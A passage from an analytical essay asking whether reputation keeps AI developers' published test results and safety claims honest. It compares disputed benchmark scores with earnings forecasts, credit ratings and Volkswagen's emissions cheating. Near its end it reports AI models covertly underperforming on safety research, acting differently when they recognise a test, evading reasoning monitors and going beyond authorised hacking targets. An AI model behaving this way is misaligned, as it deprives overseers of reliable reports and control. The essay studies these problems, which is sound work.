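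The visible consequences were mostly inside Meta. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes LeCun as saying that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Zuckerberg created a new AI laboratory led by the founder of Scale AI, and Meta paid roughly $14–15 billion for 49% of that company. It is hard to say how much of this was punishment for misleading scores, because many people considered Llama 4 a poor model and Zuckerberg might have reorganised the company even if the scores had been honest.

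Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch's GPQA comparison, although it had the largest upward difference of the eight. A developer can therefore pass a check on one benchmark even if it has misled readers about its results on others. People became suspicious within days of the release, but no one confirmed the problem until a departing executive did.

### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics that Epoch runs. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured a score of about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*; *Nobody's Perfect*). Epoch said OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and the version Epoch used had 290.

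OpenAI replied that it had tuned the released model for speed, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). Its research chief, Mark Chen, had also said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had used a lot of computing power on each problem. So the original claim was probably true, but it was a poor guide to the product, which solved less than half as many of the problems four months later. Favourable settings explain most of the difference, though the set of problems also changed, which leaves some ambiguity.

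The same announcement exposed a conflict of interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only then. OpenAI had seen many of the problems and their solutions, and had agreed verbally not to train on them. Most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had believed that only Epoch would use them. Epoch admitted that it should have pushed harder to be open about the arrangement. It had kept a separate set of problems private, so it could still test whether OpenAI's models did equally well on problems the company had not seen. Epoch also gave some evidence of its independence by publishing a result that embarrassed its funder.

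OpenAI received a few days of unflattering headlines and seems to have suffered no greater harm. It could defend itself by citing Chen's wording, which predated the complaints.

### GPT-6 Astra's changing scores

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and then republished it with different numbers. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) found the changes by comparing archived copies of the page. The table shows the main changes. The later figures come from her article and a subsequent version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor, and Claude Fable 5.1 is a competitor from Anthropic.

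| Result | 2:23 pm | About 5:20 pm | Later | Who gained from the first change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | Astra |
| Sol's hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | Sol |
| Sol on a test of attacking recent software flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% | Sol |
| Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest tier | 87.8% | 78% | 83%, then 87.8% | Astra |
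| Sol on FrontierMath's hardest tier | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | Astra |

For a few hours, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in mathematics appeared to be about 20 points instead of 10. But other changes made Astra's advantage look smaller. For example, doubling Sol's score on the software test made Astra's 39% less impressive. OpenAI also raised the scores of two Anthropic models, by 1.5 and 1.9 points, on a health benchmark it had run itself.

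OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. It said that Sol's 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores had moved just before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, suspected that OpenAI might have rerun tests until it liked the numbers. They complained that the system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

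Carelessness explains the mixture of changes better than a plan to deceive, because someone inflating Astra's lead is unlikely to have doubled its predecessor's score. But the hallucination rate halved and then returned to exactly its old value, which is more likely to have happened because staff switched between two results, or two ways of calculating them, than because of noise. OpenAI has not said which they switched. Its explanations for withdrawing the page may be better evidence about its honesty than the scores are: it first blamed a software bug, then an internet outage, and finally a reason that it said it could not disclose but that had nothing to do with the scores.

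Astra's most widely repeated score, 99.9% on a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, hardly changed after publication. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, had measured 62.7% with the standard scaffold it offers to every model and 99.9% with a version adapted to OpenAI's software. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapted version even when its reasoning was switched off, so the scaffold affected the score more than reasoning did.

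Astra's 99.9% on the adapted scaffold and its 62.7% on the standard one are both defensible scores. The adapted scaffold uses features available to any customer, and it was cheaper to run. OpenAI had also argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard scaffold understated what its models could do. OpenAI's comparison with Sol is harder to defend, because its table put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% from the standard scaffold, although the company had reported in July that its own scaffold tripled Sol's score. OpenAI disclosed Astra's scaffold in a footnote. The fair comparison, with both models on the standard scaffold, was 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still impressive.

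The Next Web admitted repeating the unequal comparison in its coverage. ARC Prize plans to publish both kinds of score side by side, which will make it harder for any developer to repeat such a comparison. OpenAI may have lost some trust among specialists, but there is no public evidence that it lost customers.

### A label on an Anthropic chart

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave only to selected partners, on April 7, 2026. A reader noticed that a chart labelled "Dishonesty rate" gave the new model the highest value, 80.0%. The chart's title and the surrounding text suggested that it showed how often models were honest. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, treats the 80.0% as an improvement in honesty over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had 76.0%. The card also describes Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best-aligned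 model on nearly every measure, so a mistaken label is by far the likelier explanation.

The reader suspected the same mistake in a chart of hallucination rates. An older Claude model had flagged both charts when the reader asked it to look for problems in the document, so Anthropic could have found them in minutes. The list of corrections Anthropic issued the next day does not mention either label. The company did remove a quotation it had attributed to Mythos Preview, which came from Claude Opus 4.6, and corrected its account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research. Two months later, Anthropic corrected the model name on several figures in another card.

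These were careless errors, since nobody gains by labelling a good result as a bad one. Anthropic listed its corrections with dates, whereas outsiders had to reconstruct OpenAI's from archived pages. Careless errors still matter to someone relying on a report, because if an obvious error in a chart can get past a company's checks, so can an error that no outsider would notice.

### When a low score is convenient

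A developer that tests whether its model could help with hacking or weapons has a reason to want a low score, because a high one may delay the release or require expensive safeguards. A simple scaffold, little computing power or a poor prompt will lower the score without the developer falsifying anything. Readers of a system card can seldom judge the quality of the elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability.

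The disputes over ARC-AGI-3 show how much a scaffold can change a model's score. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, completed every level with a scaffold built by the chipmaker Nvidia. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games, but tests of dangerous abilities often use scaffolds too. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and its model completes 42% with a plain scaffold and 54% with a better one. The developer could honestly report either score, but the promise would apply only if it used the better scaffold.

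Outside testers may have got better performance from Anthropic's models than the company did. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a review of published tests of dangerous abilities, notes that Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with those of METR, an outside tester. The reviewer assumes that Anthropic was worse at drawing out its models' abilities and says the company should explain the difference either way. This is an inference, and the two groups may have had good reasons for testing differently. The review focuses more on how companies draw conclusions from their results. A low score supports the claim that a model is safe only if the developer can show that it tried hard to get a high score and that a dangerous model would have done better.

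GLM-5.2 is a clearer case of outsiders finding an ability the developer had not reported. Z.ai published no results on cybersecurity, on whether attackers could hijack the model, or on its safeguards. CAISI found that the model's hacking ability resembled that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused to continue with any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. CAISI could discover this only because Z.ai had let anyone download the model. Z.ai had said nothing false, and checking only its published scores would have shown them to be accurate.

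*Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the Mythos Preview card, made Anthropic's testing of its system for monitoring its models sound more thorough than it was. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that testers had tried to defeat one key component, not the full system. This mistake favoured the company, unlike the chart label, but the company corrected it openly. Outsiders would have struggled to detect it because they couldn't see what the testers had done.

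Sometimes a developer's tests are accurate but miss an important danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible hacking task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's model Sol did so 48% of the time when tested without the safeguards used in the product. OpenAI had launched Sol in June, before this test existed, so its reports at the time could have been truthful and still given customers no warning of this behaviour.

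Astra did so in 0% of cases on the same test, and OpenAI called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Readers have to take much of this on trust, because four of the six safety results in Astra's launch table came from tests that OpenAI described as internal. One of the four was the hallucination rate that went from 4.2% to 2% and back, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell which figure was right. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran its own test and found that Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. This supports OpenAI's claim of an improvement, but the two tests are too different to confirm its size. OpenAI also admitted that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, though it had no obvious commercial reason to do so.

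Overall risk ratings are even harder to judge as accurate or inaccurate. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low", but it was less confident than for any earlier model that AI was not yet greatly speeding up AI research. It rated the risk from misaligned models as very low, though higher than before. Anthropic later raised that rating to "low", but this doesn't prove that the April rating was wrong, because both the models and the evidence had changed. Readers can at least check whether Anthropic explained its reasoning and admitted its doubts, and in this card it did both.

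### What the record leaves out

The number of false reports that outsiders have exposed doesn't show how honest developers are, because nobody knows how many were never discovered. Five exposed reports, for example, would mean about ten in total if outsiders discover half of all false reports, but about a hundred if they discover one in twenty. Outsiders are probably least likely to discover false claims about safeguards and catastrophic risk, so a short list of exposed falsehoods is least reassuring there.

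Press coverage makes developers look less accurate than they are, at least on claims that people can easily check, because journalists write about scores that outsiders fail to reproduce and rarely about scores that match. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's GPQA scores, but this attracted no comparable attention. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* argues that outright fraud is rare and blames most misleading scores on choices of benchmarks and methods. The known cases fit that view, although developers would try harder to hide fraud than other problems.

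It is also hard to tell why the accurate scores are accurate. Developers may report GPQA scores truthfully because they fear exposure, because their staff are honest, or because a few extra points on that benchmark would benefit them little. If fear of exposure is the reason, false reports should be more common where exposure is unlikely. The other two explanations don't predict this. Testing it would require verifying a representative sample of claims that outsiders normally cannot check. CAISI has come closest, by running unpublished tests that developers could not prepare for. But those tests measured the models' abilities, not whether developers had reported their own private tests correctly.

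In the four disputes, readers discounted the disputed scores and benchmark organisations changed some of their methods, but the companies stayed in the market. These consequences were much milder than in the simple model of reputation, where an audience never trusts a developer again after catching it in a lie. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked a newer Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, above Astra on its general index. Meta didn't need to regain trust in its own scores first, because someone else had measured the model. Independent scores make a false claim easier to expose, but they also give a developer that has lost readers' trust another way to sell its next model.

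## Has reputation kept reports honest in other industries?

AI developers have published test results for only a few years, and hardly any have suffered much for publishing misleading ones. Companies in other industries have reported on their own profits, clients and products for decades, so economists can check many more reports against facts that emerged later.

### Earnings forecasts

Many listed companies forecast their own profits. Nobody audits the forecasts, and managers may gain from optimistic ones, but the company announces its actual earnings within months. Investors therefore see many similar forecasts from the same company, each followed by the actual result, which is close to what the models of reputation assume.

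In *Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News* (2013), Ng, Tuna and Verdi studied 23,822 company forecasts from 1996 to 2008. They ranked the forecasts by how far each was above or below what analysts expected. Over the three days around the forecast, shares of companies in the best fifth outperformed those in the worst fifth by about 14 percentage points. The gap was 3 points wider for companies with the most accurate earlier forecasts than for those with the least accurate. In *Prior forecasting accuracy and investor reaction to management earnings forecasts* (2021), Hutton and Stocken also find that investors respond more to forecasts from companies with accurate records.

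Investors seem to learn roughly as Bayes' rule says they should. Chen, Francis and Jiang (2005) found in *Investor learning about analyst predictive ability* that investors give more weight to an outside analyst's accurate record when it is longer. Analysts judge the individual manager as well as the company, according to Kala, Shailer and Wilson (2024) in *Are Individual Analysts' Responses to Management Forecasts Conditioned by Managers' Forecasting Track Records?* This fits the earlier point that a company's record should count for less after its leadership changes.

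Investors may doubt a company with a poor forecasting record even when its new forecast is right. Ng and colleagues found that share prices kept moving in the direction of a forecast for three months, and that this later movement was about 3 points smaller for companies with accurate records. Investors had therefore been too sceptical of the other companies' forecasts, which gives managers a good reason to avoid a poor record. But an accurate record is only partial evidence of honesty, since some businesses are much easier to forecast than others.

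In *Management reputation for credible financial reporting*, Amberger and Stocken (2025) find that investors discount earnings news from chief executives who have both a weak reputation for honest reporting and a strong incentive to misreport.

Even in this favourable setting, reputation restrains managers less when investors cannot easily check their forecasts. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that forecasts lean in the direction that suits managers when investors would struggle to detect the bias. Koch (2003), in *Financial Distress and the Credibility of Management Earnings Forecasts*, argues that the usual penalties deter most managers from deliberate bias but may not deter those at failing companies, who have less of a future to protect. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings* points out that when managers forecast growth over three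 to five years, the company's circumstances may change before the results arrive, so investors still can't tell whether the managers misrepresented what they knew.

A reputation for competence may also give managers more freedom to delay bad news. In *Trust, but Verify*, Mukherjee, Wang and Okur (2025) found that the most able managers at large and medium-sized US companies between 1996 and 2017 were slower to recognise likely losses in their accounts. They suggest that investors and lenders trust such managers and let them set the company's reporting policy.

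Forecasts also depend on outside checking, because the earnings they are judged against come from accounts that independent auditors examine at least once a year.

### The cost of falsifying accounts

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, measured what companies lose when regulators catch them misstating their accounts. They collected all 585 US federal enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. For the 384 companies with enough data, shares lost an average of 38% relative to the market over the days when news of the case came out.

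These companies lost $152.5 billion. Karpoff and colleagues attribute 24.5% of the loss to investors correcting for the inflated accounts, and 8.8% to fines and lawsuits. They attribute the remaining two-thirds to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer the company worse terms in future. They could not observe this part directly, so it includes any other loss the first two don't explain, such as the cost of new financial controls. But even if half of it had other causes, lost reputation would still have cost almost four times as much as the fines and lawsuits.

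When a company's misreporting was exposed, it lost each dollar by which it had inflated its value, plus another $3.08. If a company that isn't caught gets the full benefit of the false dollar, misreporting pays when the chance of exposure is below 1 ÷ 4.08, or about 25%. Managers may be tempted even when the chance is higher, because shareholders bear most of the loss.

The study covers only companies that regulators caught, so it measures how severe the punishment was, not how likely it was. As a rough guide to the likelihood, Karpoff and colleagues report that the number of enforcement actions was about 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts. If every restatement reflected misconduct, the chance of exposure would be above 25%. But undiscovered fraud leads to no restatement, so the true chance could be much lower.

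Companies often revealed the problem themselves. In 194 of the 371 cases where the researchers identified what first drew regulators' attention, the company had disclosed an accounting irregularity. But these companies were under a law that requires accurate books and lets regulators act without proving intent. In another 33 cases, the warning sign was an auditor's departure. An AI developer may correct its system card voluntarily, as Anthropic has done, but if it doesn't, readers usually have no auditor whose resignation would alert them.

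### Rating agencies and the value of other business

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the rating, investors read it for free, and the loan may run for 10 or 20 years before anyone can fully judge whether the rating was right. The agencies have long argued that selling good grades would be foolish because they have nothing to sell except their credibility. Thomas McGuire, a former executive at the agency Moody's, called its track record "our bread and butter" in 1995.

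Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to many complex securities built from mortgages, which then failed. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) ask whether the agencies' concern for their reputation could have prevented this. In their model, investors don't know whether an agency is honest or strategic, and learn this from what happens to the securities it rates. The agency earns money from rating complex securities and from other business.

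A simplified version shows why the other business matters. In each period, one issuer of a complex security asks for a rating and pays only if the rating is good. A fraction λ of these securities deserve a good rating. If the agency gives a good rating to a bad security, it earns an extra fee, but with probability p investors find out and it loses all its future income, including income from other business. Let s be the share of an honest agency's income that comes from complex securities. The extra fee is then worth s/λ times an honest agency's average income per period, so honesty pays if

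s/λ ≤ δp/(1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the agency stays honest as long as complex securities bring in at most 45% of its income. Above that share, one more fee is worth more to the agency than the risk to everything else. Halving p to 0.05 halves the limit to 22.5%.

Mathis and colleagues prove that reputation disciplines a rating agency only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex securities. When those securities are a major source of income, a strategic agency always inflates some ratings, and it inflates every bad one once its reputation is good enough. Investors' trust therefore rises and collapses in cycles. An agency with a modest reputation is stricter because it gains from earning investors' trust. They trust it more as its ratings prove right, until it uses that trust to overrate bad securities, which then default and destroy investors'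 confidence.

The credit rating agencies' business had been shifting dangerously toward complex securities. Moody's revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, and Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, say that these securities accounted for most of the growth in the industry's profits.

The model suggests that, in AI, Google has more to lose from a false system card than a company that sells little except AI models, because Google also earns money from advertising and cloud computing. This holds only if advertising and cloud customers would leave over a false system card, which seems doubtful. For a company that depends on its next AI model, a favourable safety verdict resembles the fee for rating a complex security, because a large part of the company's income may depend on that one verdict.

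Mathis and colleagues recommend that issuers pay a trading platform, which would then choose the agency, so that issuers could not reward lenient agencies. Researchers later tried a similar change with environmental auditors in India. Cole and Cooley, in *Rating Agencies*, disagree that issuer payment is the problem. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even when issuers pay, and they blame regulators for relying on ratings to decide how much capital banks must hold. Both problems could arise in AI. If a law imposed expensive duties on every model above some test score, developers would want a low score even if no customer cared about it.

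### When a third agency arrived

Many policymakers believed that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, a smaller rival to Moody's and Standard & Poor's. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare the two older agencies' behavior in industries with more and less competition.

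Where Fitch gained market share, its rivals' ratings became more generous. A typical increase in its share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five, or one in nine after the researchers controlled for more differences between companies. Ratings also predicted default less well. In one comparison, companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with good ratings when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

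Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that a good reputation would bring. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this effect. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated almost all US corporate bonds whether or not the borrower wanted them to, so borrowers' shopping around for the most generous agency explains little here.

Later evidence is less clear. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the same market, controls for unobserved differences between industries, and finds no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studies government debt and finds that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, another rival, gained share. It also finds that pressure from regulators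 weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

Competition may do more good where the truth comes out sooner. Becker and Milbourn contrast their result with research on stock analysts, which found that competition improved forecasts. Analysts make short-term predictions, and the investors who use them pay for them indirectly. By this reasoning, competition between AI developers should help keep benchmark scores honest, but it could make verdicts about rare dangers less reliable.

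### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen had one of the best-known names in the car industry and expected to go on selling cars for decades, so v and δ in the basic condition were both high. Yet in 2008 it began selling diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

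The deception lasted about seven years because the cars passed the test that regulators normally used. Researchers discovered it almost by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on American roads, expecting to show that they could be clean. The engineers fitted portable equipment to three cars. A BMW generally met the limit, but two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit.

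The engineers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but Californian regulators retested them and found that they still polluted too much. Regulators then refused to approve the next year's models without an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. Independent measurement had raised the suspicion, but Volkswagen did not confess until regulators used their power over its sales.

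An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Unlike Volkswagen, the developer may not have intended this and may not know how large the difference is. But outsiders who can only repeat the developer's own tests may get the same reassuring results.

The affair cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, settlements and repairs. Its US sales fell, and Bachmann and colleagues found that its German rivals lost sales there too. But the group still sold more cars worldwide in 2016 than any other manufacturer. In the accounting cases, by contrast, lost reputation cost companies far more than the legal penalties. One reason for the difference may be that the exhaust mostly harmed people other than the buyers. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that companies caught breaking environmental rules lost about as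 much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so almost none of the loss came from damaged reputation.

That finding suggests that reputation may not keep claims about catastrophic AI risk honest, because most of that harm, too, would fall on people who never bought the product.

### Where AI claims fit

The table places three kinds of AI claim among the other cases. The entries are rough judgements.

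| Report | How soon the truth comes out | Temptation to mislead | Who pays for the report | Who bears most of the harm if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings forecast | Months | Moderate; high at failing companies | The company | Its investors |
| Company accounts | Often years | High when business is bad | The company | Its investors and lenders |
| Rating of an ordinary company bond | Years | Low for each bond | The borrower | Investors |
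| Rating of a complex security | Years | High when such fees dominate income | The issuer | Investors |
| Car emissions | Seven years for Volkswagen | High | The carmaker | People who breathe the exhaust |
| AI score on a public benchmark | Days | Moderate; high near a launch | The developer | Customers |
| Strength of an AI model's safeguards | Hours to never | High if release depends on it | The developer | Often people who never use the model |
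| Low risk of an AI catastrophe | Years; perhaps never | Very high | The developer | Potentially everyone |

Scores on public benchmarks most resemble earnings forecasts, because outsiders can check both quickly. Claims about safeguards are closer to Volkswagen's emissions figures, since the result depends heavily on who runs the test and how. A verdict that catastrophic risk is low resembles a credit rating on a complex security, because feedback is slow and the stakes are high. Like emissions figures, it also concerns harm to third parties.

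AI developers differ from all these companies in ways that could make reputation either better or worse at keeping their reports honest. Unlike a rating agency, a developer sells a product that customers can try, so it can lose some credibility and still do good business. On the other hand, thousands of researchers and users examine each new model, and a fast-growing company has more future profit to protect than a carmaker.

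There are also very few leading developers, which makes each one easy to watch but leaves customers with few alternatives if they stop trusting one. The average loss of 38% in the accounting cases may therefore overstate how much a leading developer would lose, because many of the companies in that study were small and easy to replace. The rating agencies may be a better guide. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had more than 90% of their market in 2008, and all three kept their leading positions after the crisis.

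AI also changes faster than any of these businesses. Rating agencies have used much the same scale for decades, so investors can compare old ratings with later defaults. AI developers keep replacing their tests, and each generation of models raises dangers that earlier reports did not cover. The agencies' experience with mortgage securities suggests how much this matters. They had long records of rating company bonds, but those records were a poor guide to how well they could judge a new product, or how honestly they would do so once it became very profitable.

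Predictions about rare disasters are the hardest to compare with outcomes. Suppose an agency says that 1% of a certain class of bonds will default, when the true figure is 3%. Among 1,000 such bonds, investors should see about 30 defaults instead of 10, which they would probably notice even though defaults cluster in recessions. There is no such sample of AI catastrophes, and as the earlier example of loss of control showed, readers could learn little from even ten years without one about whether a developer had understated the risk. A large enough disaster could also ruin the developer whatever it had reported, in which case the prospect of losing its reputation for honesty as well would do little to deter it from understating the risk.

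## Can a developer make its word credible at its own cost?

When the truth comes out slowly or never, a developer can still try to be believed immediately, but it has to do something that a less honest or less careful company would not find worthwhile.

### When a cost proves something

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any developer. A developer can promise that, for a set number of months, it will investigate every serious incident involving its model and publish the findings. Customers will notice if it doesn't. Keeping the promise costs the developer of a safe model 1 per month and the developer of an unsafe model 4, because an unsafe model has more incidents. The developer of the unsafe model won't copy a promise of two and a half months or longer, since that would cost it at least the 10 it stands to gain. The developer of the safe model is willing to promise up to ten months.

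Any length between those limits can therefore support a separating equilibrium, in which the two kinds of developer act differently and the audience can tell them apart. Spence made the same argument about education. The signal must be worth sending for one kind of sender and not for the other. In Sobel's standard model, every type except the worst spends more on the signal than it would if the audience already knew its type. Here the developer of the safe model gives up at least 2.5 to prove that its model is safe, which it already knows.

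The developer may even be better off without the signal. In the earlier example, the audience adopts a model once it is two-thirds sure that the model is safe. If the audience started out 70% sure, it would adopt the model without any signal, and the developer would keep the full 10. But if the signal exists and the audience treats a missing promise as a sign of danger, the developer has to spend 2.5 to avoid suspicion.

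If a promise costs two developers the same amount, it can be credible only if they gain different amounts from making it. If the investigations cost both developers 4 per month and the benefits were also equal, the developer of the unsafe model would copy every promise that the other could profitably make. But an act that costs 12 is worthwhile for a company that expects to gain 15 from years of trust, and not for one that expects to gain 10 before its owners sell.

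Most real signals only partly separate honest developers from strategic ones. If 80% of honest developers and 40% of strategic ones would send a signal, seeing it raises the probability the audience assigns to a developer being honest from 50% to 67%.

### When lying itself is costly

In Crawford and Sobel's model, false statements cost nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) adds a cost that grows with the size of the lie. This cost may come from penalties if a later check exposes the lie, from the work of falsifying evidence, or from a dislike of lying.

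If the developer wants customers to rely on its model by 0.25 more than its quality warrants, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lying does not hurt the developer, customers learn nothing from its reports. When lying does hurt the developer, the loss is assumed to be k times the square of the exaggeration. At k = 1, exaggerating by a given amount hurts the developer as much as having customers' reliance miss its preferred level by the same amount. Kartik's formulas give these results.

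| Cost of lying, k | Models whose exact quality customers learn | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0% |
| 0.1 | The worst 12% | 33% |
| 0.25 | The worst 28% | 62% |
| 1 | The worst 66% | 96% |

Nearly every developer still exaggerates. At k = 1, a developer whose model has a quality of 0.50 claims 0.74. Customers expect this, deduct 0.24 and rely on the model to the right degree. The developer gains nothing from exaggerating but can't stop, because customers would assume that a truthful claim of 0.50 was exaggerated and that the model's quality was only 0.28. The top of the scale limits how far developers of the best models can exaggerate. Those whose models have a quality above 0.66 all claim the maximum, and customers treat each of these models as having a quality of 0.83.

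Readers can learn a lot from an inflated report if they know how much to deduct. Donahue found that developers' scores were 5 points higher on average than independent ones, which suggests a rough deduction for benchmarks. But readers who apply it to every developer will underrate any that did not exaggerate, and nobody has a similar figure for claims about catastrophic risk.

### Four kinds of costly signal

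In October 2023, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, which applied the idea of costly signals to AI policy. The paper defines these signals as statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down or fails to deliver, and distinguishes four kinds.

| Kind | When the sender pays | Examples from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When it breaks a public commitment | Policy statements; public promises to test models |
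| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing and registration requirements; large test facilities |
| Installment costs | Over time | Continuing verification of AI systems; accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover some of it later | More interpretable models; helping to develop standards for AI investment |

Tying hands comes close to meeting Spence's condition, because only a developer that breaks its commitment is penalized, provided that people notice. Sunk costs are weaker evidence, since a careless company can buy the same test facility as a careful one. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. But *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus did not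 disclose its spending on safety research. A share of computing power in one week, chosen by the company, is hard to interpret, and a careless company could easily imitate it.

Installment costs are paid over time, so the audience can check repeatedly whether the developer is still paying. Reducible costs can be partly recovered later, and they can separate sincere developers from insincere ones if the sincere ones recover more. Suppose tools for understanding a model's inner workings cost 10, and a developer recovers 7 if it uses them to fix its models but only 1 if it bought them for show. If the trust they earn is worth 6, only the sincere developer will buy them, because its net cost is 3 rather than 9.

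CSET's three case studies covered military AI, governments' promises about democratic values and companies' releases of language models. Anthropic had decided early on to hold back its chatbot Claude until a rival released a similar product, and the case study on language models treated this as an installment cost. Helen Toner, a co-author, was then on OpenAI's board. In December 2023, CSET's Owen Daniels applied the idea of costly signaling to President Biden's executive order on AI in an article that CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) summarises. Developers have since provided harder tests of the idea.

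### Publishing bad results

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the people who had asked for it. In the main experiment, described in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation. One version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the other.

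The gap was still 4.7 percentage points after OpenAI removed open refusals and cases where Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every case where Astra expressed even brief ethical doubt. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation, and found no evidence of a strategic plan to obstruct safety research.

This finding was awkward for OpenAI, which had called the model the world's most aligned. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes one prominent critic calling it "terrifying if true", but also praises OpenAI for publishing it. Outsiders could not have produced some of the figures, such as those from OpenAI employees' use of Astra, where it decided to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests.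 But OpenAI might not have been able to hide the problem for long. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of AI catastrophe, had already complained in September that Astra seemed to put subtle mistakes into work for the institute.

OpenAI first noticed the behaviour on August 20, two weeks before it announced Astra, and published its report two months after the announcement. The controlled tests may have taken that long, but the timing made the admission less damaging to OpenAI because the report could no longer affect the launch.

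A dishonest developer could copy this practice by choosing which faults to admit. Suppose an admission raises the chance that the audience will accept the developer's next safety verdict from 50% to 60%, and acceptance is worth 100 to the developer. The admission brings an expected gain of 10, whether the verdict is true or false. A strategic developer will make any admission from which it loses less than 10, so it can use small admissions to gain trust for a large falsehood. An admission from which it loses 15 is better evidence of honesty, because only a developer with some further reason to be honest would make it.

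Admissions may also do more harm to a developer that has more to hide, because they encourage people to look for other faults. In comments on California's AI policy, the advocacy group CDT (2025) noted that companies may see disclosing dangerous abilities as a risk to their reputations. OpenAI's report on Astra hurt the company more than correcting a mislabelled chart would have, but the report concerned work that few customers do. It is some evidence of honesty, but not enough to settle a claim about catastrophic risk.

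OpenAI's candour about details also did not convince every reader that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. At launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* disclosed that models of Astra's class, when testers told them to try, could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. Transformer reports that the outside tester Apollo Research thought Astra's awareness of being tested greatly reduced the value of the test results. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* used OpenAI's own safety evidence to argue that the company had not shown the improvement in alignment. It is sensible to treat admissions this way, because they reveal something about the faults they describe, but the larger claim still needs its own evidence.

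### Slowing down

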